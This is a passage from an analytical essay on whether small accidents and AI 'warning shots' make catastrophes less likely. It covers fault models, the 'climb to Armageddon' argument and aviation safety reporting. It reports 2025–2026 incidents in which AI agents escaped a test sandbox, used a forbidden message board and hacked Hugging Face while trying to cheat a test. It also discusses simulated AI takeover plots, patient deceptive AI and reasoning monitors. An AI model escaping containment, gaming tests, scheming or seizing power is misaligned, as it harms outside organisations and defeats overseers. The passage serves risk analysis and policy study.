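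As with disasters and reforms, selective memory can mislead us, because repressive governments that collapsed are easier to remember than those that lasted, such as North Korea's. We can't tell from the collapses alone whether repression made collapse more likely or more violent.

Taleb and Blyth's argument about concealment is stronger. A government that bans protests and rigs elections has trouble finding out how unhappy people are, and so does any foreign government that relies on it. But free elections and a free press reveal discontent without violence, so the argument supports those and gives no reason to want riots.

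### A model of hidden faults

A simple model makes it easier to see when preventing small accidents is harmful. Suppose a system has ten hidden faults. Each year, a fault has a 10% chance of causing a small accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a large one. Either kind reveals the fault, and engineers remove it. If *S* and *L* are the yearly chances of a small and a large accident from each fault, then:

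expected number of large accidents = 10 × *L* / (*S* + *L*)

With these numbers the answer is about 0.1, because nearly every fault causes a small accident first. The table compares this with three other cases. In the last case, staff hide the small accidents, so engineers never remove the faults that caused them.

| Case | Large accidents in 20 years | In 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
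| No safeguards | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safeguards cut small accidents to 1% | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Safeguards cut both kinds tenfold | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| No safeguards, small accidents concealed | 0.20 | 0.95 | 10 |

Safeguards that work only against small accidents raise the eventual number of large ones ninefold, because faults stay hidden for much longer. Concealing small accidents is worse, because the public still suffers all of them, about one a year, and nobody learns from them.

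When safeguards cut the rates of both small and large accidents tenfold, the eventual number of large accidents is the same as with no safeguards, but they come later. The average fault lasts about 99 years instead of 10. The delay helps if people use it to find faults in other ways. For example, if inspectors also found 1% of the faults each year, the eventual number of large accidents would fall to 0.05.

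The model overstates the benefit of small accidents because it assumes that engineers always find and fix the cause. The research on rockets and mines suggested that organisations often learn little from minor failures. If only one small accident in ten led to a repair, there would eventually be about 0.9 large accidents even without any safeguards, so preventing small accidents would give up much less protection against large ones. The model also assumes that a large accident does the same harm whenever it happens. In the most radical version of the argument against safeguards, the harm depends on when the accident happens.

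### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that safety measures for AI could increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she gets it, she will climb higher before she falls, and will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their general argument has four premises:

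1. **Certain failure.** An AI system will eventually fail, where a failure means an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency.** If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

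These premises imply that we shouldn't provide AI safety measures. The only premise that has to be certain is that failure will happen. The climber might land on spikes or pillows, so a high fall sometimes does less harm than a low one, but the argument still works if higher falls are worse on average.

Cappelen and colleagues don't oppose safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time. Maintenance checklists may have helped airlines adopt larger planes, whose crashes kill more people, but the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh that harm. They present their conclusion as a puzzle and sort the possible replies into three groups.

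**Optimism** is the view that failure is not certain and that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Safety also requires ever greater precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Powerful AI might help with safety, but even if safety kept up with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and each lapse could do more harm than the last.

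**Holism** is the view that although safety makes the first failure worse, we should also consider everything that happens afterwards. People might learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. In another version, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, doing so makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but we should obviously still save it.

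One can answer the point about learning by noting that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, so climbing again would only repeat the mistake. Cappelen and colleagues admit they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a terrible first failure would end climbing forever but a mild one wouldn't. They reply to the village example that nobody can be sure the later attacks will happen, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. A system that seems safe may also attract more investment, which would make the final disaster come sooner.

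**Mitigation** aims to limit the damage from a failure, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these measures are just as fallible and can also change when failures happen. If harm grows with the square of the time before failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm, but an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. Making the timing less predictable is therefore harmful even if the average date stays the same. They accept that some measures could both prevent failures and limit the damage, as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and let her slow her fall.

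### Which premise is weakest?

Cappelen and colleagues published the argument in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, and it has drawn little published criticism. The closest is a response to a companion paper. In that companion paper, Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne described four ways humanity could survive AI and challenged each one. Svarc (2025) replied in *Defending Alignment* that they hadn't substantiated the claim that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defended several of their challenges, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

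If Svarc is right, a final catastrophe is far from certain. The premise that failure is certain could still hold, because a failure needs to kill only 10,000 people. Given enough time, misuse or a faulty control system could do that without any conflict between AI and humanity.

The low threshold is instead a problem for the getting-worse premise. If other failures can follow the first, the size of the first is a poor guide to how well things go overall. Suppose that without safety measures, the first failure kills 10,000 people and there is then a 20% chance of extinction, while with them, it kills a million people and the chance of extinction is 10%. The measures make the first failure 100 times worse, but they save about 800 million lives in expectation, even counting only people alive today.

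The "getting worse" premise therefore seems the weakest. Cappelen and colleagues say that holists reject the "comparison" premise, but holists agree that safety makes the first failure worse. They deny that a worse first failure means a worse world. The reply that each climb repeats the same mistake doesn't answer them, because it assumes that safety measures can postpone a fall but never prevent one.

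The comparison premise is true of only some safety measures. One commenter on the LessWrong post *AI safety a climb to Armageddon* objected that safety advocates mainly want a pause or halt in development. Unlike chalk, a pause keeps the climber near the ground. Another commenter pointed out that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising way to make AI safe. If so, withholding safety research might do little to slow them.

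The premise fits best where an unsolved problem would otherwise have kept a company from releasing a system. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, a forum post, argues that work on dangers that executives and officials can already see may do more harm than good, because it makes powerful AI arrive sooner while less obvious dangers remain. This claim is narrower and more plausible. It implies that researchers should work on the less obvious dangers rather than stop working on safety.

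The model of hidden faults can represent the climber's situation if the harm from a large accident grows over time. Suppose it grows by 0.5% a year. Safeguards that cut the rate of both kinds of accident tenfold then nearly double the total expected harm, from 0.10 to 0.20 times the harm of a large accident today, because they delay accidents without reducing their eventual number. But if inspectors also find 1% of the faults each year, the same safeguards reduce the expected harm from 0.09 to 0.07. So whether delay reduces harm depends on how fast the harm from a large accident grows compared with how fast people find faults without an accident.

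### Warnings without accidents in aviation

The aviation industry has found a way to learn about faults before they kill anyone. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

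In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and dangers in confidence. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names before sharing reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. This removes much of the incentive to hide mistakes that Sagan found in the armed forces. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

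Flying has become much safer over the same period. US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. Better engines, training and collision-warning equipment explain much of the improvement, and nobody knows exactly how much the reports contributed. Still, people kept filing many reports of danger even as accidents became rare, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an industry needs regular small accidents to avoid large ones.

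In the model, reporting is another way to find faults. Suppose safeguards cut only the small accidents to 1% a year, which raised the eventual number of large ones to 0.91. If confidential reports also reveal 10% of the faults each year, the number of large accidents falls back to 0.09, and there is about one small accident in total instead of ten. If, with the same reporting, the safeguards cut both kinds of accident tenfold, the number of large ones falls to 0.009.

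Reports help only if somebody acts on them, as the collision near Reagan airport showed. Airlines make millions of similar flights a year, so most faults show up many times before they cause a crash. A new weapon or a new kind of AI system might give far fewer warnings, so its developers would have to test for faults deliberately. Rival companies and governments also have stronger reasons than airlines to keep test results secret.

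## Would a mid-sized AI disaster lower or raise existential risk from AI?

Many people who work on AI safety expect governments to do little about existential risk from AI until something terrible happens. Some say they hope for a limited disaster, because it might frighten people into preventing a worse one. Others think such a disaster would change nothing or make things worse.

A mid-sized AI disaster is an event in which AI causes many deaths or great damage but society recovers. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the lower limit at about 300 deaths, a tenth of the toll of the September 11 attacks. The largest such disasters could kill hundreds of millions of people.

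The lesson people drew would depend on how AI caused the harm. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the obvious lesson would be to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. If a military drone mistook a paintball club for enemy soldiers and bombed it, the lesson would be to test such systems better or give them less authority. If an AI system seized computers and resisted its operators' attempts to shut it down, people might conclude that developers can't control what they build.

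The last lesson is the most relevant to existential risk, because the main fear is that a very capable AI system will take power from humans. A response suited to misuse could be wrong for that danger. For example, a government might allow only a few trusted companies to build powerful AI, which would do little to stop those companies from losing control of it.

### Why a disaster might make AI safer

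Arguments alone seem to change few minds about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

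The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments, but said they would change their views if AI systems showed dangerous abilities in the real world. A disaster would provide that evidence, but would do great harm. It could also make strict rules, such as a pause in development or compulsory outside oversight, politically possible, since governments find it hard to justify them against a danger that nobody has seen.

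A disaster could also come from a flawed AI system that tries to seize power too early. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum simulated 1,000 AI systems that all secretly plan to defeat humanity. Each system estimates how many years it must prepare to have a good chance of winning. The correct answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The system with the shortest, most overconfident estimate attacks first, and in repeated runs this most often happened after about 3.8 years.

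In a second version, developers release better systems over five years, and the preparation time a system needs falls from ten years to one. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years too early, because the weakest systems start first and are the worst at judging their chances.

The writer presented these as illustrations rather than predictions, and the results depend on having many plotters whose errors are independent. In that case, the chance that nobody attacks too early is about one in eight with three systems and one in 1,000 with ten. But a few companies build the most capable systems, using similar data and methods, so the errors might not be independent. A thousand copies that all make the same mistake behave like one system, which is as likely to attack too late as too early and, when early, is off by only 1.6 years on average.

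The first attack can also succeed if progress is fast relative to the early systems' errors. In another simulation, developers released systems over 50 years, during which the preparation time needed for a successful attack fell from 100 years to one. Even the overconfident early systems planned to wait for decades, so a capable later system attacked first and won. With an initial requirement of 70 years instead of 100, the first attack was premature again.

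An early attack might be so clumsy that people laugh at it. The writer expected this to be a problem only if attacks were few, because people would notice a series of increasingly serious ones.

### Why people might miss the warning

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used COVID-19 to test how governments respond to warnings. He recalled advising people in early 2021 to improve governments' handling of biological risk as practice for AI, and judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". Yet banning gain-of-function research should have been easier than restricting AI, since only a few researchers wanted to do it and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. AI companies have enormous commercial reasons to continue, and the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe is more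 abstract.

Readers replied that governments had acted firmly on other dangers. Governments spent heavily to fix the Y2K computer bug before it could do much damage, tracked dangerous asteroids, and helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. One reader blamed the loss of $30 billion in proposed American pandemic funding on a lack of public campaigning rather than a general inability to act. Another pointed out that activists often expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform.

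A defender of Soares answered that controlling AI is much harder than anything governments have achieved before. If, after a pandemic, campaigners couldn't get governments to match their own past performance, it would be unwise to rely on governments to exceed it.

The United States decided in 2026 to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which weakens Soares's example because governments are more responsive than he suggested. But the decision came more than six years after the pandemic began and applies in only one country. If an AI disaster took as long to produce a similarly limited rule, the rule might come too late.

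Bensinger thought a warning would probably come late, if at all. He gave a 12% chance that a disaster of the size he had in mind would happen before AI either destroyed the world or made it safe. He put the chance of one more than six years before that point at 6%, and the chance of one within those six years at 10%. These two figures add up to more than 12% because there could be more than one disaster.

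He also doubted that people would draw the right conclusions. A disaster can frighten people, but they don't learn from it how AI systems work or which policies would help. Strict rules might slow careful developers more than reckless ones, and frightened people tend to make hasty decisions that are hard to reverse.

Bensinger illustrated this with a scenario in which a disaster happens in 2023 and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrives in 2050. He gave an 85% chance that the disaster would have no major effect, a 12% chance that it would make the situation much worse and a 3% chance that it would make it much better. He called such numbers very unreliable.

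Even with these numbers, the disaster might not be harmful on average. Bensinger assumed only a 1% chance of a good outcome without it, so a 12% chance of losing all of that lowers the chance by at most 0.12 percentage points. If "much better" means raising the chance of a good outcome from 1% to 10%, a 3% chance of that adds 0.27 points. The disaster is harmful on average if the improvement is small, for example from 1% to 2%. Someone who starts with a 90% chance of a good outcome has far more to lose, so optimists about AI have more reason than pessimists to fear a random shock.

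Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone if people built it with current methods. Their online supplement *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and they can blame it on something other than the danger of superintelligence.

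For example, if a terrorist used AI to create a biological weapon, AI companies might say the real problem was the terrorist, and ask to move faster so they could build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say a more intelligent AI would have noticed.

Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that engineers could learn enough from an AI failure to fix the cause. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA could identify probable causes such as damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, because its engineers understood every component. AI developers train their systems rather than designing each part, and often respond to bad behaviour by training the system until the behaviour becomes rarer. Investigators can often tell from records what an AI system did without knowing why training produced the behaviour or whether it will return.

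Soares and Yudkowsky don't rule out a strong response to a mid-sized AI disaster. They note that American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so. Politicians might similarly use a disaster caused by a weak AI to justify banning superintelligence, but only if enough of them already wanted a ban.

### How a disaster could make things worse

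A disaster might convince governments and companies that AI is powerful rather than dangerous. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew about Soviet advances in weapons, but the satellite made them feel threatened. Within a year, Congress passed a law putting large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. The launch led to a race rather than restraint, and an AI-assisted attack by a rival state could well do the same.

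Even a clear warning might not stop a race to build AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to model the race, and concludes that a warning won't change the race much unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. Under some conditions, a warning can speed the race up.

A disaster could convince a country that AI is more dangerous and still leave it better off racing to build it. Suppose a country's future is worth 100 if it wins the race, 20 if its rival wins and nothing if AI destroys everyone. The rival will build AI whatever the country does, and joining the race gives the country an even chance of winning. If the risk of destruction is 10% whether or not the country joins, joining is worth 54 and staying out is worth 18. If a disaster convinces the country that the risk is really 40%, the values fall to 36 and 12, but joining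 is still worth three times as much as staying out.

Now suppose that anyone who joins must pay a charge worth 30, for example through strict liability for the risk they create. At a 10% risk, joining is still better, by 24 to 18, but at 40%, staying out is better, by 12 to 6. The warning now changes the decision because the country can avoid the charge by staying out. *Strategic Preemption* similarly argues that a warning works only if it is severe enough to bring in liability rules or agreements to share extreme profits. But the example assumes that a second competitor adds no danger. If it does, or if each country can verify that the other has stopped, fear alone gives them more reason to hold back.

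Military use creates a similar problem, because an army may see frightening technology as an advantage. Ukraine's general staff has credited robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%. People who see robots lost instead of soldiers may want their own army to buy more robots, even if they fear the same technology in enemy hands.

A disaster could also concentrate power by leading a government to ban private development of advanced AI and continue it in a secret national project. Fewer organisations would then be racing, which could help, but outsiders would find it harder to notice mistakes or resist abuse. Bensinger thought a government project would probably go worse than leaving development to existing companies.

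Finally, a disaster could overwhelm governments while AI development continues. A severe pandemic would fill hospitals, disrupt trade and occupy political leaders for years. It might slow AI research much less, because data centres need few people on site.

Forecasts offer some indirect evidence about these effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, AI experts thought extinction from AI was more than twice as likely if a warning called "administrative disempowerment" occurred by 2030 than if it didn't. In this scenario, AI systems deprive people of basic freedoms on a large scale, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

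The experts may not have expected the warning to cause more risk, since, as a reader pointed out, such an event would also be evidence that AI was dangerous all along. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 30% chance of causing extinction, or fairly safe, with a 4% chance. A disaster happens in 60% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones, and always leads to safeguards that cut the chance of extinction by a fifth. The chance of extinction is then 19% after a disaster and 13% without one, even though every disaster makes people safer.

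The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the experts may have expected this warning to provoke little reaction. In their earlier study, participants worried about AI said that a series of increasingly destructive AI incidents would lower their estimate of existential risk, mostly because people would respond to them.

### Eight criteria, and an AI-assisted pandemic

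A framework from 2026 lists eight criteria that an event must meet to prompt effective action against superintelligence. The table applies them to a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help.

| Criterion | What it requires | Would an AI-assisted pandemic meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausibly, since AI can help more people work with dangerous pathogens and safeguards are imperfect |
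| Timely | It leaves enough time to prevent something worse | Uncertain, because governments would be busy with the pandemic |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment, not a gradual change | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider | Yes |
| Attribution | People believe AI caused it | Probably not |
| Backlash | They turn against further AI development | Probably not |
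| Response availability | Well-placed people have a suitable policy ready | Depends on preparation |

Attribution would be difficult because scientists often can't establish where a pandemic began. They still don't agree where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza first appeared. To attribute a pandemic to AI, they would have to show that someone had made the pathogen and that AI had given important help. The pathogen might contain no sign of either.

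An AI company's records could provide the missing evidence, but only if the company had kept them. Companies may soon delete conversations that their safety systems don't flag as dangerous, and a system that failed to stop the misuse might also have failed to flag it. The attacker could have spread the work over several accounts and AI models, or used a freely available model on private computers. A company that did find the evidence would have a strong reason to hide it.

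Even if investigators proved that AI had helped cause the pandemic, people might not turn against AI, because scientists would probably also be using it to develop vaccines and treatments. Governments could reasonably respond by using AI to screen orders for synthetic DNA or detect new outbreaks. These measures would reduce the risk from engineered pandemics, but they would also give governments reasons to want better AI. The pandemic could therefore raise existential risk from AI while lowering existential risk from engineered pathogens.

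An AI-assisted cyberattack would probably be easier to attribute to AI. In one breach of Mexican government agencies, the speed at which the attackers changed their code was a clear sign of AI assistance. A backlash would still be doubtful, because companies can argue that defenders need AI as much as attackers do. To provoke one, the attack would also have to disrupt ordinary life. A 2015 attack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline did not physically damage its pipeline, but it caused fuel shortages and panic buying, and the White House became involved.

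The criteria are useful for finding weak points, but I think they are too strict as requirements. An event needn't be very unexpected to change policy. Pandemics and oil spills have done so even though specialists had long warned about them. Under the framework, an event also succeeds only if it leads to action against superintelligence, so one that led to compulsory testing or incident reporting might not qualify even if those measures reduced risk. Several partial warnings could also achieve together what none would achieve alone, as the framework's proponents accept.

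### Does anyone have to die first?

Some advocates of stopping superintelligence reject the idea that governments will act only after a disaster. They argue that AI differs from most dangers politicians have ignored because a single incident could kill everyone, including the politicians, and that leaders who understood this would treat AI like a possible war with a powerful rival. Governments recognised the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted disarmament.

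The nuclear example is evidence that leaders can take an untested danger seriously, but not that they will respond safely. The United States reacted to the possibility of a German bomb by building its own. The United States and the Soviet Union then failed to agree on the details of disarmament, and an arms race followed.

There is better evidence that harmless events can draw attention to AI. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, six worried participants lowered their estimates of existential risk, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. ChatGPT also drew the attention of the founder of PauseAI US, who left another field to campaign for a pause. But she already had detailed views about language and computers, so she immediately saw why a machine that could hold a conversation mattered.

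People without such views might interpret even a deadly event very differently. Suppose an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients to reduce suffering and costs. Hospitals might at first blame power cuts or faulty software. By the time investigators found the true cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story.

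In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen makes a more fundamental objection, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot are promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. His example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people found the threats alarming, but others found them funny because the chatbot couldn't carry them out. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug, and people got used to it.

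This objection applies best to near misses, since people wouldn't treat thousands of deaths as a joke. But they would still have to decide what the deaths were a warning about.

### The beliefs behind the disagreement

People who expect rapid progress in AI have more reason to think a warning will come too late. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, which would leave plenty of time to learn from disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because society has less time to adapt. Some forecasters expected warning events to prompt protective rules before AI killed 10% of humanity.

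The disagreement also depends on whether early failures will resemble later ones. Some people think only a narrow range of ability would let an AI system do frightening damage but still fail to take over. A system in that range might realise it was likely to fail, and wait. Others answer that people of ordinary ability do frightening things all the time, so AI systems could steal money or threaten their users long before they could take over.

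Developers might learn the wrong lesson even from frequent failures. They could gradually eliminate careless theft and obvious threats, leaving only systems that behave well until they are strong enough to win. In the earlier model of hidden faults, a patient, deceptive AI system would be a fault that causes no small accidents. Early failures would then help only if people used them to anticipate a kind of failure they hadn't seen.

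How much a disaster helps also depends on whether good policies are ready. Suppose AI systems become able to cause a disaster three years before they become able to take over, and a disaster is equally likely at any point in between. If a new law takes two years after the disaster, it has a one-in-three chance of arriving in time. If officials have prepared well enough to cut that to six months, the chance is 83%. With a ten-year gap, the chances are 80% and 95%, so preparation matters more if progress is fast.

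Preparation seems to be at an early stage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) studies rules for deciding when an AI incident requires a wider response. It found no earlier work that had used real incidents to test whether such rules detect the events they are meant to catch. Without good rules, officials might not recognise a serious incident in time to act.

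Supporters of faster development, such as AI companies and defence ministries, will probably also have proposals ready after a disaster. Governments may prefer a plan to build defensive AI because it doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI.

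## What did the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 change?

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of several organisations. Nobody is known to have died, and the damage was tiny compared with the disasters Bensinger had in mind, which would kill at least 300 people. The incidents are therefore only a first, partial test of whether warnings make people safer. They can show whether companies and governments take precautions after an alarming event that does little harm. Even if the response was weak, a deadlier event might produce a stronger one, because organisations usually learn more from accidents that hurt somebody.

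### The incidents

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. People chose the targets, but Claude did most of the work, and a few of the attempts succeeded.

The most alarming incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped from their closed test environment, shared discoveries on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on the test. Many already had the answer, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they found it. They kept attacking for days without improving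 their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had carried it out.

OpenAI then invited in METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt's summary (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what happened before and after that week.

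At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Another incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

In the espionage campaign, people misused AI. No human told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so that incident is more directly relevant to the fear that developers will lose control of their systems.

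### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation because agents had overloaded a piece of internal software. The leaders in charge didn't know about the message board. They had the software rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and allowed the tests to resume. By 8 July the agents had made a new board.

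This resembles NORAD's response to its false alarm in 1979. In both cases, people repaired the immediate fault without asking what else the event revealed. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs. It paused training only after its agents had harmed another company, which fits the finding that organisations learn little from near misses.

OpenAI also uses automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it hadn't switched them on for the tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the same incident. It is less clear how well the monitors would detect misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

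### The reactions, sorted by force

The table lists the main reactions in 2026 and whether anyone is obliged to follow them.

| Reaction | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Would be binding, but Congress hasn't passed it |
| OpenAI pauses some training | August, and again from about 20 September to 1 October | Voluntary |
| Anthropic pauses outside hacking tests and some riskier training | August | Voluntary |
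| OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules | 9 September | Verbal |
| Company leaders call for slower development; "Pacing the Frontier" letter | By early October | Verbal |
| United States and China agree to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | 25 September | Verbal |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Voluntary |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | Voluntary |
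| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation of AI companies | 30 September | Legally backed, but sets no safety rule |

The FTC, which enforces American consumer and competition law, can compel companies to hand over documents. None of the other measures adopted so far has legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

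The agreement between the U.S. and China mainly commits the two governments to talk. In *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject of the dialogue "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese government calls it "AI". A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful, as the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis was, but only if both governments use it honestly.

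Meanwhile, companies kept releasing more capable models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing its first pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

President Trump also refused to slow AI down. He has argued that slowing down would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also said people had to be careful with it.

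In February 2026, three months after reporting the espionage campaign, Anthropic loosened its safety policy by dropping a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The campaign wasn't enough of a warning to preserve the promise, and the decision shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. The decision isn't evidence that people ignored the July incidents, which happened five months later.

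### What did the incidents cause?

The clearest effect was on OpenAI. In August, it paused reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the pause to the escape of an unreleased model. OpenAI also moved staff to safety work and delayed its largest planned training run.

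It also introduced more lasting rules. Monitors must now cover training and tests in which its more capable models use software tools. If a monitor raises the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI says it also made these changes because Astra was so capable, so it would probably have made some of them without the incident, though perhaps later or in a weaker form. It is also hard to tell whether the incident led OpenAI to shelve the release. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly failed to stay within its authorised limits in OpenAI's own tests, which might have stopped the release anyway. But OpenAI had more reason to take that result seriously after causing a public scandal.

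OpenAI's explanation of the incident is some evidence against Soares and Yudkowsky's prediction that companies would blame a disaster on something other than the danger of AI. OpenAI partly blamed weak security, but it also described how training had rewarded cheating and how the models rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It was easier for OpenAI to be candid because the damage was limited and the investigation had left little doubt about which models were responsible. A company facing lawsuits over thousands of deaths might be less forthcoming.

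The incident also led OpenAI to look for others. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its own breaches, some of them months old, nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. The timing suggests that OpenAI's accident prompted Anthropic to check its records, though Anthropic may have been checking already. In the earlier model of hidden faults, a small accident can help mainly by leading people to find faults that have not yet caused a large one.

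The incidents are harder to connect to what governments did. The strongest link is to the AI Kill Switch Act, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the incident. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

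Yet the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Excluding tests may be reasonable, because companies that had to report every bad result might test less, but an escape from a test can harm outsiders as much as a failure in a product.

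Other measures were already under way. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on overseeing the most advanced AI, grew out of a draft from June. The FTC investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The September agreement between the United States and China revived and extended the talks on AI they had held in Geneva in 2024. The incidents may have helped all three, as SARS sped up the revision of the health regulations.

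The main inspiration for a separate bipartisan Senate bill was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI would escape human control, according to people involved in the negotiations, whom LaCasse cites in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. This supports the view that politicians can respond to AI risk without anybody dying first. The incidents' own influence is also harder to isolate, because politicians heard about the attack, the resignation and the capabilities of new models within a few weeks of each other.

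### Did public opinion change?

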